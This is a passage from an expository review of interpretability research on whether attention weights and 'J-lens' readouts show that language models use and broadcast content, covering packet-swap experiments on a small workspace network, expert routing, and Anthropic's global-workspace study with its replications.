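They learned the coefficients from interventions. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed about half of the sources at random, by masking them in every layer, and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. They did this 32 times per example, then adjusted the coefficients so that the weights predicted these changes.

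Suppose one head gives "spider" a weight of 0.2 and "the" a weight of 0.6, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.1. "Spider" has the higher average weight, 0.45 to 0.35. But if the first head's coefficient is 5 and the second's is 0, "the" has the higher importance score, 3 to 1.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on a reasoning model's use of its own intermediate steps. The method predicted the effects of removing sources about as well as one that runs many ablations on every new example. It consistently beat gradients and a plain average of the weights. The plain average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, so averaging over heads can lose useful information in the weights.

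Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that they reflect fairly stable differences between heads. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach to predict the effect of blocking regions of an image, with one feature for each of a model's 1,152 heads.

This is the best evidence that attention weights can indicate use, but it depends on calibration. The weights predict the effects of removal because tens of thousands of ablations were used to set how much each head counts. Each head gets a single coefficient, which can't capture a head that does different jobs in different texts. The formula also adds up the sources, so it can't represent a case where two sentences each contain the answer and removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot.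 Like the ablations used to fit it, the formula scores a whole word or sentence rather than a particular content.

The choice of head matters even more when the answer depends on several records. Allchin gave three pretrained models questions in which one record pointed to another, and they answered 81% to 95% correctly. When Allchin combined the attention of all heads, the top-ranked records included both of the right ones in at most a tenth of the questions the models answered correctly. The top-ranked records of a single head, chosen beforehand on separate examples, included both in 39% to 71%. Allchin arrived at the same head whether choosing it by the effects of interventions or by using labels for the correct records.

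## In networks built with a competitive workspace, is the winning content used?

A large attention weight should be the most reliable evidence of access in networks with a built-in workspace, such as the one by Goyal and colleagues, where every module can read the winning content. However, modules may still receive that content without using it.

Most tests of such networks measure accuracy and then remove the workspace. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) found that measures of access collapsed in small agents without their workspace, although a fixed rule, not a competition, assigned its slots. Removal shows that something necessary passes through the workspace, but not what it is or what the receiving modules do with it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu designed a test for this.

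### A language model with four modules

He and Wu built a language model with 6.9 million parameters, called AFGW, whose modules can exchange information only through a workspace. Each input describes a small world of four objects, four people and four places. One module reads only the records of who holds which object, and another reads only the records of where each person is. Two other modules receive no records and only compete for the workspace.

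Answering "Where is the football?" therefore requires a fact from each reader. The location reader always answers this type of question, so it is the receiver. The holder reader is the source because it has the fact the receiver lacks.

The model goes through four rounds for each token of its answer:

1. Each reader queries its own records. The queries depend on the question, the reader's current state and the latest broadcast.
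2. Every module writes a packet, a vector of 640 numbers. A reader's packet contains a short summary and the words it has just retrieved.
3. A softmax divides a total of 1 among five options, which are the four modules and an empty option whose packet is all zeros.
4. The model adds up the weighted packets and sends the result to every module:

broadcast = sum over modules of (module's weight × module's packet)

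This is the arithmetic of an attention head, with packets in place of value vectors.

The part of the model that produces words can read the receiver's state and what the receiver last retrieved, but not the workspace, so a packet can affect the answer only through the receiver. He and Wu fixed which records each module reads and which module answers. The model learned everything else, including what to send, from the final answers alone.

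### Ignored, relayed or recombined

Suppose Jeff holds the football and is in the room, and the model correctly answers "room" when asked where the football is. The source may have sent "Jeff", and the receiver then looked up Jeff's location in its own records, which He and Wu call recombination. Or the source may have computed "room" itself and the receiver only passed it on, which they call relay. The model would fail without its workspace in both cases.

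To tell them apart, He and Wu replaced the source's packet with one from another world, a form of activation patching. In the original world, Bill is in the hospital. In the other world, Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. The answer after the swap shows what the receiver did:

- "Room" means that it ignored the new packet.
- "Kitchen" means that it relayed the other world's answer.
- "Hospital" means that it combined "Bill" from the packet with its own record of where Bill is.

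"Hospital" is the hybrid answer, and it is wrong in both worlds. If Bill were in the hospital in both worlds, relay and recombination would both give "hospital", and the swap couldn't distinguish them.

Prakash and colleagues relied on the same idea when their patch produced "beer", which was wrong for both stories. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) used an earlier version of it on 18 ordinary language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Moving the vector at the last position from one prompt to another could make a model answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the hybrid answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gave a correct answer, so hybrid answers aren't limited to toy networks.

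He and Wu first checked their test on four small networks designed to allow only relay or only recombination. The test identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to four main AFGW models, which answered 98% of the two-fact questions correctly (2,006 of 2,048). Replacing a single packet produced the hybrid answer in 97.2% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. After the swap, the other world's answer appeared in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%. Swapping a packet that no module would read changed nothing.

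This is strong evidence that the receiver used the content. The recombination is less surprising, because the source couldn't read the location records and would have needed an indirect way to find the answer. But He and Wu also trained eight models in which either the source or the receiver could read both kinds of record, and all eight still recombined.

The models also depended on the workspace more than the design required. With every broadcast set to zero, they answered only 21% to 27% of the two-fact questions correctly. The best possible guesses from the receiver's records alone would have been right 46% to 53% of the time. Accuracy on one-fact questions fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

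### How the message affects the answer

The broadcast can affect the answer in two ways. It can change the receiver's queries, and so which record the receiver retrieves, or it can change the receiver's state directly. He and Wu tested the two routes with a pair of interventions:

- **Restoration:** they kept the swapped packet but gave the receiver the queries from its original run. The original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the changed queries were necessary for the effect.
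- **Installation:** they kept the original broadcast but gave the receiver the queries that the swapped packet had produced. This gave the same answer as the swap in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the changed queries were also sufficient.

Either test alone could mislead. If an effect needed both the new broadcast and the new queries, restoration would remove it, but installation would not reproduce it.

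Random changes of the same size left 93% to 97% of the swap's effect in place. The queries also carried a specific name. When He and Wu inserted queries from a world where a third person, Cara, held the football, the model answered with Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention.

So the message "Bill" acts as a pointer, much like the labels that Prakash and colleagues found. It shifts the receiver's reading weight from Jeff's record to Bill's, raising the weight on Bill's record from about 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63.

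Swapping only the packet's retrieved words produced the hybrid answer in 1,741 of 2,048 cases, while swapping only its summary produced it in 41. The softmax gives both parts the same weight because it weights the packet as a whole.

He and Wu also built a version with three receivers, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights. After one packet was swapped, all three receivers gave their own hybrid answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the swap. This is direct evidence that several processes can use one broadcast, which most experiments on transformers don't provide. It is still limited evidence of broad availability, because each receiver uses the name in the same way, by looking it up in a list.

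### When the receiver only forwards the answer

Two other models show how little accuracy and removal can reveal. Both had the same design, and in both the source could read all the records. He and Wu trained one of them with random answers in the receiver's records, so only the source could work out the right answer. The other model's training left those records intact. Both had intact records during testing, with these results for 512 questions:

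| | Random records in training | Intact records in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 | 512 |
| Correct without the workspace | 45 | 121 |
| Other world's answer after the swap | 511 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after the swap | 0 | 512 |

The first model relays, while the second recombines. He and Wu also tested ordinary swaps, where the two accounts predict the same answer, on a separate set of 512 questions. Both models followed the swapped packet every time.

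Four more models learned to relay when He and Wu randomised the receiver's records in only a quarter of the training examples. These models gave the other world's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases.

He and Wu treat recombination as the computation that the workspace theory describes. But a relay can still be a form of access, because reporting a content is one of the uses in Block's definition, and a process that puts a finished answer into words may not need to add anything to it. In both models, the output depends on what the source sends. The models differ in where the reasoning happens and in whether a person's name or a place crosses the workspace.

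### A broadcast that makes no difference

A network with a workspace can also solve its task without using the broadcast. He and Wu trained two models with four modules, four rounds and a competitive broadcast, but let one module read all the records. The workspace had a separate slot for the question's goal, and the part that produces words could read the workspace directly. The models answered questions about short stories of people moving around and picking things up.

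Both models answered every test question correctly. Setting the broadcast to zero changed none of the 2,048 outputs. Setting the goal slot to zero as well, so that the modules received nothing from the workspace, still left 2,017 correct. Replacing the broadcast in all four rounds with one from a run on a different question also changed no outputs. The single reader could follow the chain from object to person to place by itself.

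Swapping a broadcast can reveal use that zeroing it misses. In two other models, He and Wu added a second route between the readers and switched off the workspace in half of the training examples. With the workspace zeroed, these models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. But a swapped packet changed 76 and 134 outputs to the hybrid answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The models had learned to answer without the workspace but still used it when it was available. In the single-reader models, neither test detected any use of the workspace.

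This result shows that having a competition and a broadcast doesn't guarantee that the modules use what they receive. It doesn't establish that a content won the competition and went unused, because He and Wu don't report the routing weights for the single-reader models. The empty option may have taken most of the weight, leaving little to use. The workspace also affected the output, since the models lost 405 answers when He and Wu cut its direct connection to the part that produces words.

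### What does the winning weight show?

The routing weights come from four smaller-scale runs of AFGW, which He and Wu call confirmation models. These have the same design as the main models but learned from a quarter as many groups of worlds, and they answered only 64% to 75% of new two-fact questions correctly.

In the round that matters most, the source received an average weight of 0.956 to 0.995 and had the largest weight in every case. Lowering this weight also weakened the effect of swapping the source's packet. When He and Wu lowered it to 0.3, the swap had 46% to 60% of its full effect, and at 0.01 the swap had only 1% to 3%. In a trained model of this kind, a weight near zero is therefore good evidence that little of that packet reached later computation.

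A weight of 0.97 is much less informative about what the packet contained. He and Wu compared the weights in pairs of worlds, such as one where Jeff has the football and one where Bill has it. On average, turning one set of weights into the other would require moving only 1.8% to 3.4% of the total weight. For two unrelated questions of the same type, the figure was 2.3% to 3.8%. The source wins because this type of question needs a fact that only the source can read, and its weight is about the same whoever holds the football.

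The packet swap shows this more clearly because He and Wu insert the new packet after the model has computed that round's routing scores. The source's weight in that round therefore stays exactly the same, but the answer still changes from "room" to "hospital". The weight identifies the winning module but not its message or what the receiver will do with that message.

This also weakens the comparison with a contest between contents. The same module wins on every question of a given type, which looks more like a learned schedule than two stimuli competing for a person's awareness. He and Wu designed the task so that one module always has the missing fact. A task in which several modules held relevant facts would test competition better.

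Nor does a content need a dominant weight in order to be used. He and Wu trained another version of each main model with all five weights fixed at 0.2, so the source got no more weight than the empty option. The results for 2,048 questions were almost the same:

| | Learned weights | Weights fixed at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,006 | 2,001 |
| Correct without the workspace | 488 | 495 |
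| Hybrid answers, one packet swapped | 1,990 | 1,835 |
| Hybrid answers, three packets swapped | 2,001 | 2,001 |

The models use the content whether the weights are learned or fixed. Learned weights seem to concentrate the message in a single packet, while fixed weights spread it over several rounds.

Lowering the source's weight to 0.3 removes about half of the swap's effect, which may seem to conflict with this result. The difference is probably due to training. A receiver that has always received the source's packet at nearly full strength responds poorly to a faint one, whereas a receiver trained with weights of 0.2 has learned to use faint packets. If so, the size of a weight means little without knowing what weights the rest of the network was trained with.

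### Evidence from larger models

AFGW is tiny compared with current language models, and its artificial worlds guarantee that each question has one missing fact. The mechanism carried over, without further training, to worlds with twice as many objects, people and places. It also appeared in models that used memory slots in the style of Goyal and colleagues. But these networks are all small, and their designers chose where to put the workspace.

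In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a softmax router picks a few subnetworks, called experts, to process a token, and weights their outputs. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether an expert's weight predicts the effect of removing it. They used three trained models, five layers in each, and 200 tokens per layer. For each token, they separately removed the active experts with the largest and smallest weights, and compared how much each removal harmed the next prediction.

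Removing the expert with the largest weight did reliably more damage in only one of the 15 layers, the last layer of a model called OLMoE, and the effect there was small. One reason is redundancy. In the layers tested among OLMoE's first ten, even removing seven of the eight active experts made little difference on average. These results apply to workspaces only by analogy, because a router doesn't select content.

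Routing weights still matter in such models. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that keeping a router's choice of experts but discarding its weights raised perplexity by 49.7%, while choosing the experts at random raised it by 1,667%. Unlike the AFGW models with fixed weights, this model could not adapt to the change. The results suggest that the choice of experts matters much more than their exact weights.

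He and Wu also tried their method on an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named the owner of something, then received a table of names and locker codes and had to give that owner's code. They replaced the vector at the generated name with one from a run in which the model had named somebody else. The model gave the new person's code from the original table in 71 of 128 cases, compared with 12 without the swap.

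In this test, the attention weights accounted for nearly all of the swap's effect. The swap changed 72 outputs. Restoring the original attention weights at the answer position in layers 20 to 27 brought back the original output in 71 of these cases, and putting the changed weights into the original run reproduced the swap's output in 71. Both interventions worked in 70 cases, compared with only 2 for random changes of the same size. Restoring the value vectors while keeping the changed weights brought back the original output in only 18 cases.

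This is good evidence that attention weights can determine which content a model retrieves. But He and Wu swapped the generated name, and its influence appeared as a change in attention to the table, so a researcher who looked only for a large weight on the name could miss how the model used it. The test also covers only one lookup in one model, where He and Wu knew which content to swap. The model could also reach correct answers by other routes, since it still answered 69 of 128 questions correctly after they removed the name's keys and values from every layer, compared with 100 before.

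## How is access measured in language models without attention weights?

In experiments on people, the usual sign that a content has gained access is that the person can report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic therefore looked for the internal directions that make a language model likely to produce a given word, and then tested whether the model also uses them in its reasoning. They define these directions without attention weights and, unlike He and Wu, don't start from a content chosen in advance. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

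### The Jacobian lens

A slight change to the residual stream vector at one position passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that gives the size of each of these effects per unit of change. Gurnee and colleagues compute such tables on 1,000 prompts and average them for each layer:

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(vector at position t in this layer), over all prompts, all t, and all t′ from t onward

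In a prompt about legs, a little more "spider" in the vector might mainly raise the score of "eight". Across many unrelated texts, effects that depend on the topic should largely cancel out, leaving the general tendency to output "spider" at some point.

To read a vector h in a middle layer, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last steps:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm is the final normalisation, and W is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The readout, called the J-lens, is a ranked list of words. Leaving out J gives an older method, the logit lens, which is less reliable in earlier layers.

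The J-lens gives each token its own direction in each layer, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the J-space could cover most or all of the stream, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues also computed the lens with the attention patterns held fixed, and their qualitative results stayed the same. This version ignores any effect a content has by changing where heads attend. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend much on such effects, although in He and Wu's test on Qwen, the swapped name worked by changing where heads attended.

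### Swapping one content for another

A swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the stream and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the vector at some position is (3, 0.5, 4), where the first two entries are the amounts of "spider" and "ant" and the third stands for everything else. The swap turns it into (0.5, 3, 4).

When the model had silently picked a sport and was about to name it, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changed its answer to rugby. The method partly guarantees this result because it looks for directions that affect what the model says, so a comparison with the rest of the representation is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, which carried only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials,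 compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

Reasoning is a harder test because the content doesn't have to appear in the answer. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but "spider" appears in the J-lens in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The model combines the new animal with stored information about leg counts, which He and Wu would call recombination. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer matching the new word in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

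Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers directly, by about 17% of the model's layers. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", the two swaps should have worked at the same depth. In a larger set of 90 questions, the J-space part again had the larger effect. Swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, so most of its effect had come from putting the concept back into the J-space.

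To test broad availability, the researchers made the same swap while asking the model different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This seems too strong, because the researchers made the swap at every position across a band of layers, which would also have changed separate copies if they all used the same direction. The result is better evidence that the model represents the country in the same format for different questions than that it keeps only one copy.

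The swap also worked less reliably than the example suggests. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens beforehand. The swap failed most often on number words, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

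### Influence without access

The most important experiment for the question of access uses a passage in Spanish that never names its language. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question about the passage, with these results:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
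| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or reasoned from it, but left the last two tasks largely unaffected. All of these tasks depend on the passage being in Spanish. The language therefore influences the continuation without going through the J-space content that the model reports from. Ablating every trace of Spanish would presumably spoil the continuation, but this would show that the model uses the language without showing that the language is available for report.

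The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of these tasks. So a content can also be in the J-space when the model doesn't use it for the task. Like an attention weight, a readout alone doesn't show that the model used the content.

This experiment leaves a gap because the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still attend to the Spanish text itself when continuing it. Another experiment helps to fill that gap. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters each line contains. Sonnet 4.5 broke the lines in about the right place even though no numbers appeared in the J-lens anywhere in the prompt. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers now appeared at 20 positions. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed the answer to "65". The lens can evidently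 detect a character count in the J-space, so finding none in the first task suggests that the count wasn't there. The model was using the count to break lines, but the count entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or reason with it.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a related finding by Bogdan and Lindsey that a model can store a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person, and in another once the text has moved on. Only the first format is accessible when someone asks the model explicitly about the information. A probe that finds a trait somewhere in the stream therefore doesn't show that the model can report it.

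Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of a model's work depends on the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider's legs fell to almost zero. The model's ability to classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. Much of what influences a model's output therefore seems to bypass the J-space.

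### Which heads relay J-space content?

J-space content can spread to later layers through the residual stream and to later positions through attention heads. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions.

To find the heads that relay this content, Gurnee and colleagues used the value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on. They multiplied each J-lens vector v by a head's combined value-output matrix and scored the result in two ways:

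- **Gain:** the average length of the output, divided by the average for random directions.
- **Label preservation:** how reliably the output for v points more towards v than towards other J-lens vectors.

A head that turned "spider" into a strong "ant" would have high gain but poor label preservation. The researchers ranked the middle-layer heads separately on gain and label preservation, judged each head by its worse rank, and called the top 1% broadcast heads. These heads scored much higher on J-lens vectors than the best heads for other kinds of direction, including a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, scored on those directions.

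They then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero, and compared this with removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers. At each position they listed the top 25 words in the J-lens and counted how many were still in the top 25 afterwards. In the most affected layers, 67% of the words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% for the random heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

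The effect on reports was larger. In one test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, added a J-lens vector such as "lightning" while it read the message, and asked what it noticed. The model named the added concept in 54% of trials. Removing the broadcast heads reduced this to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower the rate. This is good evidence that the broadcast heads carry content the model needs for its reports, and the researchers identified them without looking at where any head attends.

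Attention weights still matter for broadcast heads, since a head with a weight of 0.01 on "spider" will usually relay little from that token. A large weight in a broadcast head should therefore be better evidence that J-space content moved than the same weight in another head.

In their invited commentary on the study, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find the evidence about these heads inconclusive. The scores are averages over many J-lens vectors, so a head could score well by relaying only part of the J-space or by copying it imperfectly. They would be more convinced by heads that relay more of the J-space and copy it more faithfully.

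### How much fits, and how does it get in?

A workspace should have limited capacity. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active beyond what random directions would give, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance. Dehaene and Naccache point out that human working memory usually holds three or four items, but that the words for several of the 25 vectors may describe one thing.

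Lists of unrelated words gave a lower estimate. At each comma, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the J-lens across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two appeared in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly the whole category appeared after a few items, including animals that the model had not yet reached. When the list switched to colours, the animals largely disappeared after one colour word.

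One set of contents displaces another at the same position, which looks more like competition between contents than anything in a softmax does. But the capacity figures depend on the J-lens. Butlin and his co-authors note that it can only find concepts with a single-token name, so the workspace, if there is one, may hold contents that the figures leave out.

Dehaene and Naccache were more concerned about ignition, the abrupt entry of contents into the workspace. They wrote in their first draft that the study hadn't demonstrated it, and proposed testing for it by showing a model an image at different contrasts. If the J-space ignites, its contents should switch on at a threshold contrast, while earlier layers respond gradually as contrast increases.

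Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment with ambiguous words. They replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries:

mixture = (1 − α) × vector of country B + α × vector of country A

They varied α from 0 to 1 in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", with 16 pairs of countries. In each layer, they scored where the resulting vector lay between its value for pure B (0) and its value for pure A (1). In the early layers, the score roughly followed α, so a mixture with 60% of A scored about 0.6. From about 38% of the way through the model, where readable content also begins to fill the J-space, the score stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them as α changed. Even the most ambiguous mixtures tended to resolve to one country or the other.

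Dehaene and Naccache updated their commentary to say that the J-space quickly becomes all-or-none, but they still list ignition as not fully demonstrated. Caution is also reasonable because the full vector switched sharply too, and the J-space was only somewhat sharper, so the effect isn't specific to the J-space. In addition, every mixture contained strong evidence for some country, so the experiment shows how the model chooses between two contents but not whether a faint content stays out altogether. The test with image contrast would address that question.

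What causes a content to enter is less clear. Instructions partly control it. When the model copied a sentence about a painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" appeared in the J-lens. Questions can have the same effect without naming the content. In one test, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. Asked to predict the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage.

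Attention must play some part in this, because the question came before the passage and only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. But the head that brings in the question doesn't necessarily bring in "adjective", which the model has to work out from the passage. A large weight on the question could therefore coincide with a content gaining access even though the question never contained it.

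Gurnee and colleagues state that they haven't identified how contents enter the J-space, so their study doesn't establish whether attention weights predict entry. To test this, a researcher could record the weights and the J-lens readouts on the same runs. If weights predict entry, contents from heavily weighted positions should appear in the J-space at the receiving position more often than contents from lightly weighted ones. To show that the weights cause entry, the researcher would then have to change the weights alone, since an earlier computation might cause both the weights and the entry.

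For Butlin and his co-authors, the missing account of entry is one reason to separate three claims:

- Some representations are accessible, in that the model can report them and reason with them.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects.
- The stream is a global workspace as the theory describes it, which also requires specialised modules and a broadcast to all of them.

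They think the study strongly supports the first claim and gives suggestive evidence for the second. They point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later words, so it could group together contents that become accessible through separate mechanisms. This seems right, and the swaps don't rule out that possibility, because changing one content at a time provides little evidence about whether all the contents become accessible through the same mechanism.

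### Do other models show the same pattern?

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated parts of the study with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, though individual results were mixed. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about something worked moderately well. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but tests with planned rhymes and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

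The most relevant result here, for questions like the one about the spider, was unclear. Swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the final answer worked better at every stage. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related directions. In that case, swapping countries could change the capital without a second step of reasoning. He finds the original study's evidence for a "cognitive space" of intermediate results compelling, but takes no strong view on whether that space resembles a global workspace.

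Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the J-lens to models that take images as well as text. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 photographs, each with three chosen objects. For each photograph, they asked three questions, each pointing to one object without naming it. In each layer, they checked whether the right object's name ranked above the other two for all three questions. This almost never happened in the early layers, but the success rate rose sharply in the middle ones. The rate rose much less with a plain grey image, so the wording of the questions explains only a small part of the effect.

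This test measures how a question changes which contents a researcher can read just before the answer. Showing that the model uses those contents requires an intervention. Huang and Wang showed the model a Canadian flag, asked for the country's capital, and swapped the single directions for "Canada" and "Australia". The model still answered "Ottawa". They then described each country with 25 directions, including one for "maple", and replaced the stream's content along those directions with content from a run with the Australian flag. The answer changed to "Canberra". Across many pairs of flags, even five directions per country switched nearly every answer to the other country's capital, when the researchers chose the directions that best reconstructed the model's state. About eight directions based on forms of the country's name switched fewer than half.

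A failed swap may therefore mean only that one word was a poor description of the content. The high success rate also calls for some caution, because the replacement content came from a run in which the model was computing Australia's capital, and the researchers inserted it at every layer of the language part. They kept the names of capitals out of the chosen directions, but the swap may still have transferred some of the finished answer along with the country.

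Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, measures something further from access. For each layer, he trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy:

accuracy at layer ℓ = lowest + (highest − lowest) ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (ℓ − midpoint)))

The index is β, the steepness of the rise. It averaged 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba models, which have no attention. Rahbar takes the difference as evidence that attention provides a global broadcast. Shuffling the labels lowered the average index from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index responds to real structure in the text.

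It is weak evidence of ignition, however. In ignition, the response rises abruptly as the stimulus gets stronger, while the index measures an abrupt rise from one layer to the next. When Rahbar weakened the input by hiding some of the words, the index didn't consistently rise with input strength. The high values are also hard to interpret because the probes provide only one measurement per layer. He gives the width of the rise as about 4.39 ÷ β layers, which is 0.03 layers for a β of 130. And a probe shows that a classifier can read the information, but the model may still be unable to report it at that point, as the character counts show.

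An appendix to the same paper also proposes a "broadcast score" based on attention weights. For a feature that is active at certain positions, the score is the share of heads in the next layer whose largest weight falls on one of those positions. If six of eight heads put their largest weight on "spider", a feature for the animal that was active only there would score 0.75. A feature for singular nouns that was active only there would also score 0.75, even if all six heads passed on other information. Rahbar leaves results for the score to future work.
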